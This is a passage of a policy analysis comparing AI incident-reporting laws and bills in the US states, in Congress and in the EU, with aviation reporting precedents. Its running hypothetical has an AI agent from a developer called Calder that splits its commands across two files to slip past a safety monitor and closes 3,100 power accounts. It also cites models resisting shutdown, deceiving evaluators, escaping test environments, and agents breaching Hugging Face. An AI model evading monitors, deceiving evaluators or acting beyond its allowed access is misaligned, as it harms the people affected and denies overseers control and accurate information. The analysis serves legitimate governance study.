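The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, includes all three protections. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's page on the bill lists no other sponsor. A broader draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte also included incident reporting, but Moran thinks a separate bill could win support from both parties more easily, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS, a business news site. In his office's press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces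 AI Incident Reporting Act*, Moran says the aim is for the government to have "the information needed to act quickly".

The Commerce Department would first decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred, and sooner if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines produce unreliable reports when they are set as if the company had already found the root cause. The bill largely avoids this problem because it allows an incomplete first report and requires updates as the developer learns more.

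Developers would have to report many more events than under California's law. These would include a model trying to resist shutdown, deceive its evaluators or gain unauthorized access, even if nobody was hurt. Developers would not have to report such behavior if it happened only in a test designed to provoke it and didn't suggest that the model would do the same in ordinary use. They would also have to report credible attempts to steal a model's weights and, even if no incident had occurred, evidence that a model could substantially help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

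Near misses are reportable too, but the definition is narrow. The event must have been reasonably likely to happen, must have posed a serious risk, and must have been prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as luck, a user's lack of skill or an outsider's intervention. If the developer's safeguard stopped the event, this clause does not apply, although another might. Officials would therefore learn more about these outside causes than about which safeguards work. The forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels, so under the bill companies would in effect accept having to report more in exchange for a rule that almost nobody may use the reports against them.

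Each report must describe the event and say when the developer discovered it. It must also identify any known attacker, vulnerability or failed safeguard, and describe any implications for national security or public safety. The bill does not separately require the developer to say who was affected. Most of the required details could be dangerous to publish, which makes secrecy easier to defend. The focus on such details also means that Calder's customers might learn little from the report even if they could read it.

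The bill exempts everything developers submit from the Freedom of Information Act and from state and local disclosure laws. The exemption has no end date and covers command logs and calendar dates equally. Under another bill, summarized by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), developers' audit reports would instead be published with redactions.

Nobody could use the report in court against the developer that filed it. The same protection would cover material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. But Calder's engineers would also need to work out what went wrong to fix the monitor, so their analysis would serve another purpose and the customers' lawyers could probably still demand it. According to Hoefer, the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 asks developers for root-cause analyses and after-action reports, which might be exposed in the same way. A nervous company could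 therefore write a frank report for the government and a vague analysis for its own engineers, which would be bad for safety.

Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. They could still use it to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty itself. Penalties for violating that duty would be up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. The line between preventing a risk and regulating is unclear. If Commerce told Calder to stop using the faulty monitor, Calder could argue that this was regulation.

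The most important limit on this protection is that a developer would remain liable for anything others could prove without the report. A customer suing Calder could use the power company's records, demand Calder's server logs and its engineers' emails, and question the engineers under oath. But the customer would first have to suspect that an AI agent had closed the account, and the report that records this would be confidential.

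Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of each report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing and otherwise within 30 days. It could also share reports with other agencies, which would have to observe the same restrictions.

### Who gains from the stronger protections

Critics can accept the records exemption and still object to the rest, because once attackers cannot request a report, keeping it from a judge or regulator protects the company without further improving public safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank commenting on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, treats liability for severe harms "with no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop for developers' other duties. A safe harbor shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Moran's bill doesn't create a blanket safe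 harbor, because companies stay liable for what others can prove independently, but it does remove what might be the clearest evidence.

Arnold and Llerena support confidentiality because it reduces the downsides of reporting, but they think a report loses most of its value if it stays with a state agency that has limited authority. They write that after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, outside experts and employees of rival companies examined the published facts and raised questions that would improve any further investigation.

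Secrecy may also favor large companies, because a small developer that never hears about a failure is more likely to repeat it. The Frontier Model Forum has so far tried its information-sharing agreement only among its six members, though it says it is working to include others. It reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but its brief describes none of them. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that it was unclear how companies were carrying out or using the agreement. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that the White House's unpublished rules for reviewing frontier models also favor large companies, which had seen the rules when most open-source developers had not.

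Defenders of the stronger protections answer that without them, the reports that courts and regulators argued over would say very little. *Responsible Reporting* recommends safe harbors for this reason, modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation. On this view, Calder's customers lose nothing, because they can still use every fact they could have found without the report, and they gain if a franker report leads to a quicker repair.

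This is a fairly good answer where reporting is voluntary. It is weaker when the law compels the report, because customers could have used the report if the same law didn't keep it from them. But a fine is better at making a company file a report than at making it write a frank one. Commerce would have to suspect that something was missing before it used its power to demand the underlying records, and a carefully vague report might never arouse suspicion. So there is a reasonable case for keeping the report itself out of court, if protection makes companies more candid.

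The bar on regulators is harder to defend. Ortega's proposal has the same national-security aims as Moran's bill, but it would let the agency investigate an incident and then require developers to improve their safeguards. Without that power, the agency in the electricity-grid example could have learned how the attacker got past Llama Guard but could not have made anyone fix the weakness. A narrower rule could forbid fines based on a company's own report but let officials, who are best placed to act on the report, order fixes. That would remove much of the fear of punishment.

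GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends piloting safe harbors for candid, early reports. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The two proposals could work well together because investigators who examined Calder's logs and interviewed its engineers would establish the facts without relying on Calder's report. A court or regulator could then use their findings while the report stayed confidential.

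## The case for a mixed regime, and the laws that have one

Some fields in Calder AI's hypothetical report could help an attacker, while others could only embarrass the company. A mixed regime would send officials the whole report but publish only the fields that are safe to release. Calder's customers could then learn when the agent closed their accounts and how many other people lost service, but the published version would leave out how the agent got past the monitor.

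The split might also make companies' reports more candid. Calder's engineers would write for officials who need to know what failed, and the public version could leave out the engineers' guesses about who was at fault. A customer's lawyer could still use the published facts, but a company would have less to fear than if the state published the whole report.

The compromise works only if officials receive enough detail to understand the event and have the power to act on it, and if the public version keeps the facts that are safe to publish. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on this pattern since September 2025. But the reports they require contain too little detail for officials to learn much, and the public versions can leave out nearly everything, including facts that would endanger nobody.

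### Where "trust but verify" came from

California's approach began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill and asked research leaders at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for a report on governing the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles and the slogan "trust but verify". It recommends that lawmakers draw on companies' expertise and require them to publish information about their systems, but also set up independent ways to check their claims.

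Adverse event reporting means collecting accounts of harm once a product is in use. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments need these accounts because no safety policy can prevent every bad outcome. They add that agencies could often deal with a problem using powers they already have. For example, a consumer-protection office might not need a new AI law to act on a report that an AI sales agent lies to customers. Officials therefore have good reason to share reports with other agencies, since the agency that receives a report may not be the one that can act on it.

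Under another principle, public-facing information sharing is a key instrument of transparency, alongside whistleblower protections and outside evaluations. The principles therefore support informing both officials and the public. They do not specify how much of an individual incident report the public should see, which is what the two camps disagree about.

In a Carnegie report from November 2026, a year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose the reasoning behind them. Government bodies then check what the companies say.

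This is a strong argument for sending detailed reports to the government but a weaker one for keeping them from everyone else, because researchers and journalists can check claims too, as they did with California's list of high-risk systems. The Carnegie report also concedes that the government's part of the system is unfinished, since California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

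Neither report comes from detached outsiders, since some of the writers have close ties to the system they describe. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first, contributed to the second, and has since joined Anthropic, which has to file under SB 53. Michael Chen, another contributor to the Carnegie report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings. Cuéllar and Chen worked on the reports before taking those jobs, and their experience is useful.

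*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed a scheme with a middle tier of outside experts and other developers. An outside expert could have told Calder's regulator that the monitor's weakness was familiar, and the two other companies that license the monitor could have fixed their own copies. No state has put this middle tier into law.

### SB 53, from the event to the yearly total

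The California Legislature's reasons for passing SB 53 reflect the split between public and confidential reporting. It found that compulsory reporting was necessary to inform "the government and the public", but it mentioned only public authorities when explaining the need for incident reports. The public would mostly get its information from the safety frameworks and transparency reports that companies post online.

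**What counts.** Most people would probably expect a company to report the theft of a frontier model. SB 53 requires this only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The four kinds of critical safety incident treat harm differently:

| Kind of incident | Does someone have to be hurt? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes, death or bodily injury |
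| A catastrophic risk that comes true | Harm must occur, but it can be damage to property alone |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Calder's agent closed 3,100 accounts and left forty homes without power, but it injured nobody, so this was not a loss-of-control incident under SB 53. It might still count as deception, because the agent split its commands between two files and the monitor missed them, but only if Calder concluded that this was a deceptive technique and that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that preferred not to report could easily conclude otherwise, and nobody outside the company would have seen the log.

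Suppose instead that a man in one of the forty homes relied on a ventilator and was injured when the power failed. Calder would now have to report the event if it was a "loss of control", a phrase SB 53 doesn't define. It plausibly covers an agent that uses a stolen password to get past the limits on its account, but Calder could argue that its customer had configured the agent badly.

Calder noticed the incident on 9 March, so under the 15-day rule its report would be due by 24 March, four days after Calder patched the monitor. The state might therefore learn of the weakness only after Calder had fixed its own copy, while the two other developers were still using unpatched copies.

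If the agent had still been cutting off customers on 9 March, Calder would have had 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, of the imminent danger. That warning need not go to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53's records exemption covers incident reports submitted to that office, so it doesn't appear to cover a warning to the police. The police would probably have to rely on the ordinary exemption for investigation files to withhold it.

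SB 53's reporting section requires Calder to send officials a short statement, but not its command log or an explanation of why the monitor failed. Calder could include both, and could amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. These rules should deter lies, but they don't prevent a company from filing a truthful report that reveals very little.

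This undermines the main argument for the split. If officials received the full log, they would have good reason to keep it confidential. But the minimum California requires contains hardly anything that could help an attacker, and the state keeps it just as secret.

Members of the public, such as a nurse who treated the injured man or an employee of the power company, could file a report through the state's portal. But they would have to explain on the form why the incident qualifies, and the nurse would know only that the power had failed. She probably wouldn't know that an AI agent had closed the account, let alone whether the model behind it had used enough computing power to be a frontier model.

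The office "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public. This is understandable, since an open form can attract minor complaints, such as those about a chatbot's rude answers. But it also affects the public record, because the yearly report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed. If officials did not review the nurse's report and Calder never filed one, the incident would not appear even in the total.

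The records exemption seems to cover the nurse's report too, because it is not limited to reports from companies. She could still publish her own copy.

Bommasani and colleagues' argument about existing powers depends on reports reaching the agencies that have those powers, but SB 53 lets officials decide whether to share them, even with the Legislature. The law also doesn't require California's Office of Emergency Services to warn other developers that share a weakness, although the office could perhaps do so without passing on the report.

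If California sends a copy of a report to a federal agency, that copy becomes a federal record. Someone could then request it under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which SB 53 cannot override. To withhold the copy, the agency would need an exemption under federal law.

SB 53's yearly anonymized report, which begins in January 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't expressly require the office to post the report online, but it exempts the incident reports, not the anonymized report, from public records requests, so members of the public should be able to request a copy.

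If Calder's incident happened in March 2027, it would be counted in a total published around January 2028. The office could withhold the date, the number of customers and the towns involved, even though none of these would help an attacker once Calder and the other two developers had closed the gap. The argument for a mixed regime would support publishing those details much sooner.

The office may decide that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as California's and let companies comply with that instead. The federal rule "does not need to require" a report to California. A developer that followed it could therefore report only to the federal government, and California would have no reports from that developer to count.

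SB 53 doesn't include the stronger protections in Representative Moran's bill. Its reporting section doesn't keep a report out of court or stop the attorney general from using one as evidence, so Calder would have a reason to say little in its short statement.

### Five versions compared

Two other states have adopted the Californian model with changes. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the definitions, and the Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains the current reporting rules.

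Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the law also takes effect on 1 January 2027 but many of its duties begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later start date for incident reports, so that duty appears to begin on 1 January 2027.

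The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would create a national system. The table is based on the bill's text of 22 July 2026.

The EU separately arrived at a similar division through its AI Act and Code of Practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that many frontier AI frameworks require incident reports but set different deadlines.

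| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public-records status | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53, in force | Four kinds of incident; weight theft and loss of control require death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Exempt | Yearly anonymized, aggregated report from January 2027 |
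| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four, with the same injury tests | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Exempt, as are copies sent to other government bodies | Similar yearly report from January 2028, plus other safety information the office thinks relevant |
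| Illinois: SB 315, from January 2027 | The same four, with the same injury tests | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | The state emergency agency and the attorney general; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Exempt | Similar yearly report by January 2029, plus other relevant safety information; redacted compliance audits |
| United States: FRONTIER Act, a bill | The same four, but weight theft and loss of control require no injury | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Commerce Department, and state attorneys general who opt in; for imminent danger, law enforcement | No express exemption in the incident-reporting section; general FOIA exemptions apply | Yearly anonymized, aggregated report to Congress and the president from January 2028; redacted audits and assessments |
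| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; under the Code, serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Officials must protect confidential information; no blanket exemption for incident reports | No duty to publish incident reports or a yearly total |

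None of the five laws requires anyone to publish an account of an individual incident. The US laws all exclude from their yearly reports anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

### What New York and Illinois changed

The shorter deadline is the most obvious change. Under either law, Calder would have had until about 12 March to report the ventilator case, eight days before it patched the monitor. Officials could have used those days to find out who else was exposed.

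Illinois's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's law contains the same test but also allows 72 hours from "a determination" that one has occurred. A company might argue that it had made no determination until its lawyers finished reviewing the logs, so Illinois probably has the firmer deadline.

Illinois also sends every report to two offices, the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and both must review it. This partly addresses the worry that a single office could ignore a report without anyone noticing. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general. When it decides whether to share a report with other agencies, it "may consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" them. A cautious official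 in New York would therefore have less reason to withhold a report.

When New York's office shares a report, the copy stays exempt from disclosure under the state's records law. That should make officials more willing to share, because another state agency could not release the report to a requester. As in California, the state exemption does not apply to a copy held by a federal agency.

The yearly reports could be the most important difference. California requires only "anonymized and aggregated information". New York and Illinois also require officials to include any other information they consider relevant to frontier model safety, and the text doesn't limit this to totals. An official could therefore publish a short account of how Calder's agent got past its limits, once the developers had repaired the monitor, as long as the account revealed no trade secrets and endangered nobody.

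Neither state requires such case studies, and an office that wants to avoid trouble can leave them out. But these clauses would let officials give the public roughly what a mixed regime is meant to provide, without a change in the law. New York's first yearly report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029, so it is too early to tell whether either office will include case studies.

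From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The audit covers the part of the law on safety frameworks, which must describe how a company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. An auditor might therefore report that Calder had failed to follow its own procedures. But the duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, and the law doesn't require the auditor to check whether Calder filed on time.

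The states also set different terms for accepting a federal rule in place of their own. If New York accepts one, companies must send the state copies of their incident reports when they file them with the federal government. Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits, including audits of incident reporting, but its law doesn't expressly require copies. New York's office would still have the reports it needs to compile a yearly total, while the offices in California and Illinois might not.

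### The gap in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would cover more incidents than the state laws because it doesn't require an injury for weight theft or loss of control to be reportable. Calder would have to report a stolen model even if the thief had not yet used it. The closure of 3,100 accounts would probably be reportable too, even if the man had not ended up on a ventilator.

The bill doesn't define "loss of control" either, and the definition matters more without the injury test. One company could report only an agent that had copied itself to an outside server. Another might report every agent that ignored an instruction, making the important cases hard to find among trivial ones. The Commerce Department can require extra information, which could clear up some of the confusion and give officials what SB 53 doesn't guarantee, such as the command log or an explanation of the failed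 safeguard.

Officials would also have more power to act, which makes the argument for giving them the full record much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. After a critical safety incident, the department could order a new outside assessment of a very large developer, meaning one that in the previous three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

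But the bill's protection for incident reports is incomplete. Its section on outside assessments expressly exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials submitted under it from FOIA. Incident reports come under a different section, which has no such exemption. The same is true of the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers would file every three months.

Under the reporting section, the developer files an incident report through a confidential channel, and only staff with "a specific need to know" may have access to it. These rules should prevent casual leaks inside the department, but they don't clearly defeat a FOIA request. A statute enacted since 2009 counts as a separate ground for withholding records only if it cites the relevant paragraph of FOIA, and the need-to-know rule doesn't mention FOIA.

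The department would therefore probably rely on FOIA's general exemptions. The most useful is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The bill's confidential channel would help a company show it had that assurance. Other exemptions cover properly classified information and some law-enforcement records.

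Under a general exemption, unlike a blanket one, FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In Calder's case, the department could withhold the log and the description of the monitor. But a requester might well obtain the date of the incident and the number of homes without power, because the department might struggle to explain why those facts were confidential commercial information.

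The lack of an exemption thus comes closer to a real mixed regime than anything the states have passed. Each field of a report would be released or withheld according to the danger of publishing it, instead of the whole report being withheld. The process would also be slow and uncertain. A requester would need to know or guess that a report existed, and might have to sue to get it. Companies would be less sure what could become public, which matters if fear of publicity makes them less candid.

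The gap may well be a drafting oversight, since the bill restricts access to incident reports so carefully that its sponsor probably did not intend journalists to have them. Congress could close it with a single sentence. A clear rule would better serve those who favor partial publication, for example one that makes the date, the harm and the developer's name public after the problem is fixed.

Another problem is that state attorneys general could opt in to receive copies of incident reports, but the need-to-know rule binds only the federal Under Secretary who runs the system. The reporting section doesn't specify how a state must treat its copy, so a report could be confidential in one state and partly public in another. Requesters would then apply to the state with the most open rules.

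The bill's yearly report would disclose slightly less than the states' versions. Besides the usual exclusions, it would omit anything that compromised a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Calder's monitor is presumably such a mechanism. Congress might therefore learn that a developer had lost control of a model but not what kind of safeguard had failed, which may be what lawmakers most need to know.

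Some of this could become public through the outside assessments of very large developers, which would take place at least every six months. Those developers would have to publish each assessment, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. An assessor who examined Calder's monitoring after the March incident might describe the failure, even though the incident report would remain confidential.

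### Europe's confidentiality duty

The AI Act generally restricts what officials may disclose. Article 78 requires the European Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in their work, especially by protecting trade secrets, source code, security interests and the integrity of investigations. Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, applies that protection to the information they provide. California's exemption, by contrast, doesn't forbid disclosure.

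The European rule covers only the confidential information in an incident report. Anyone can request a document from the Commission under the EU's 2001 access-to-documents regulation. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must generally also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If only part of a document falls under an exception, the Commission must release the rest.

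A European requester could in principle argue that the public needs to know about Calder's five-day delay, but the Commission would have strong grounds to refuse while it was investigating, and the dispute could take longer than the repair. The state exemptions in California, New York and Illinois contain no public-interest test.

Officials get a fuller account of an incident in Europe than in the American states, because the Code requires a root-cause analysis and regular updates. Its deadlines are shortest for the most urgent cases. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It must report a serious theft even if nobody has been injured.

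The power cut to forty homes would be a borderline case. It affected infrastructure, but it lasted two days and the power company could reverse it, so the two-day deadline probably wouldn't apply. The injury to the man on the ventilator might count as serious harm to health, in which case the fifteen-day deadline would apply.

The European system is weaker on public disclosure than on confidential reporting. It has no equivalent of the American states' yearly total, and the Code's provisions on publishing summaries cover safety frameworks and reports on models, not individual incidents. European officials could know much more about Calder's failure than Californian officials, but the European public might learn even less than the public in California.

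### Reporting to Washington without a law

Federal incident reporting depends on cooperation until Congress passes a bill. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 cover more incidents than the state laws do, because an event can count as a control incident even if it affects no outsider. Calder's account closures would appear to qualify easily as control incidents.

The guidance's separate practices for informing the government, affected people and the public are a sensible way to set up a mixed regime, because the power company, its customers and a federal security agency need different information at different times. But Calder could follow only the practices for informing the government, or none of them.

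The guidance is not a statute and cannot amend FOIA, so it creates no new exemption for voluntary reports to a federal agency. A company would have to rely on the same general exemptions as under the FRONTIER Act. It would be wise to ask for an assurance of confidentiality before sending anything, because an assurance would strengthen a claim under Exemption 4, and officials who want frank reports have good reason to give one.

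In the autumn of 2026, Emil Michael, the defense official in charge, had still not settled the details of the White House task force's reporting process, so companies couldn't be sure which officials would read their reports or what the public would receive. If the Defense Department ends up holding the reports, it might classify some on national-security grounds, and the public couldn't get those through an ordinary FOIA request.

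The voluntary channel is therefore the most likely to cover near misses and contained failures, but it offers the weakest guarantee that anyone will hear about them. A company can decide whether to report and how much to include. No law requires the federal government to publish even a count of the reports it receives.

### What California plans to change

California may soon collect more reports. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends that the state expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require outside testing and gain the power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

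These recommendations would strengthen the official half of the system. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive reports but doesn't let it order a repair or stop a model. With the power to shut models down, the state could act on a warning that an agent was still cutting off customers' electricity. A broader reporting trigger could also cover events that injured nobody.

The announcement doesn't propose publishing incident reports or narrowing the records exemption. It does quote Nick Maduros, the state's government operations secretary, as saying that "more oversight and transparency are urgently needed", and the plans include greater transparency about AI systems that help build their own successors. But if California broadened what triggers a report and left the rest of SB 53 unchanged, officials would receive more reports while the public would still learn only how many there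 were.

The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Many may fall outside SB 53, as the state official said of OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach. The first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, before the recommendations are likely to take effect, so it could show very few incidents or none for a year in which the governor's office counted dozens.

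## Does publication make firms report less?

Supporters of confidential reporting predict that companies would report less, or less frankly, if their reports were public. Nobody has been able to test this prediction on frontier AI developers, because no state publishes their individual incident reports. The evidence comes from older industries, mainly aviation, where regulators have argued about the question for fifty years.

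The evidence that seems to favor secrecy comes from reporting systems unlike SB 53's. American pilots and their colleagues send NASA about 100,000 confidential safety reports a year, and reports in Denmark rose steeply after a 2001 law made them confidential. Most of those reports came from individuals and described events that hurt nobody, and the rules that kept their names confidential also protected them from punishment. SB 53 applies to companies, mostly concerns deaths and injuries, and offers no such protection.

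### A pilot's choice and a company's

Suppose a pilot descends to the wrong altitude and climbs back before anyone else notices. If she reports it, other pilots could learn from her mistake, but she could lose her license, and the authorities may never find out if she keeps quiet. Whether she reports it may well depend on whether she is promised secrecy or immunity.

Calder AI, the invented developer whose agent cut off power to forty homes, has less choice about reporting. Its customers know that the lights went out, and the law requires a report if the event qualifies. But Calder could argue that the event doesn't qualify, file a bland two-sentence report, or avoid finding out why its monitor failed. Publicity might encourage any of these, and counting reports wouldn't show that a report was bland or that Calder hadn't investigated.

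Wei and Heim found a similar division when they compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Compulsory systems generally cover serious harm, and a regulator usually runs them. Most don't let companies report anonymously, though some keep the company's name from the public. Near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and researchers agree that regulators shouldn't punish people for reporting their own near misses.

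Near misses matter because they are so common. In one hospital study in the comparison, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A law that requires reports only of serious harm therefore covers a small part of what engineers could learn from, and firms choose whether to report the rest.

The comparison can't show whether publicity deters companies from reporting, because Wei and Heim looked for common practices in industries with well-established reporting systems and didn't measure how rule changes affected reporting. They also found little research on anonymity in mandatory reporting by companies, the kind SB 53 requires.

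### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop near Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

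The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a voluntary reporting scheme in spring 1975. It offered to waive penalties for people who reported promptly, unless the event involved a crime, an accident, recklessness or gross negligence. But pilots who reported their own mistakes were still telling the agency that could suspend their licenses. Reynard writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the industry's "misgivings" about this soon became obvious. In August, about three months after the scheme began, the FAA agreed that NASA would collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

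This history mainly supports sending safety reports to someone other than the regulator, though people often cite it as proof that the reports must be confidential. The FAA had already promised not to use the reports against the people who filed them. The handover to NASA meant that the names would go to an agency that couldn't punish pilots instead of one that could. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's later explanation that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The change had little to do with whether the public could see the reports. The first scheme was also too short-lived for a fair comparison of the number of reports before and after the handover.

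ASRS also publishes a great deal. Someone who files a report puts their name on a strip at the top so that NASA's analysts can phone with questions. The analysts then return the strip as proof of filing and remove the names of people, companies and aircraft. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, they destroy the original report, so nobody can obtain the name through a records request. The reports they select for fuller analysis go into a public database, with the writer's own account of what happened. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency doesn't check whether these accounts are true. People have still searched them more than 420,000 times since 2006.

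Pilots have admitted mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) even though they know strangers may read their reports. Reynard, who directed the system, found human error in more than 70% of its first 297,000 or so reports, and writes that most people were frank about their own part. So at least some people will write candidly for publication if nobody can identify them. ASRS has never published reports under their writers' names, so its record doesn't show whether people would be as candid if they were named.

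It is also hard to separate the effects of secrecy and immunity in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, because it offers both. Its immunity takes two forms. "Use immunity" means that the FAA won't use a report, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone. "Transactional immunity" protects a pilot even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The FAA may still record the violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her license if she didn't break the rule deliberately, reported it within ten days, and had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. Reynard thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but calls use immunity "essential".

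Two pieces of evidence support Reynard's view that the waiver of penalties is less important. First, ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first three months, and over 99% of the relevant ones carried the writer's name (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, 1976). The FAA asked 169 times whether anyone had reported a particular incident, and found a report in only 16 cases. So most of the early reporters don't seem to have been trying to escape a penalty that the FAA was already considering. Second, reports kept coming after the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes growth from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000.

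Numbers like these are at best a rough guide to candor. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, then 106,087 in 2023. The promises to pilots hadn't changed, but there were fewer flights on which something could go wrong during the pandemic.

### Denmark changed everything at once

Denmark has the closest thing to a direct test of whether publicity reduces reporting. In 1997 the country's aviation authority had to release the contents of its incident reports under the freedom of information law. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped sending the authority extra information. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors.

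A fall of that size is hard to dismiss, but these were voluntary reports, and at the time Danish law didn't protect the pilots who wrote them from prosecution. A pilot who saw the reports in a newspaper had reason to worry about being prosecuted as well as embarrassed. The figure is also a simple before-and-after comparison, with no evidence of what would have happened without publication.

The Danish parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. It exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and made it an offense for officials to disclose them. It also made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report, and gave reporters immunity from punishment if they filed within 72 hours, except after accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) notes that gross negligence also falls outside the immunity.

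Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records a rise of more than 75% in pilots' reports. The Danish aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007.

We can't tell how much of the 75% rise was due to secrecy, because pilots also no longer had to fear prosecution and now faced a fine for not reporting. And if pilots' reports had halved by 1998 and never recovered, the rise would only have brought them back to roughly their 1996 level.

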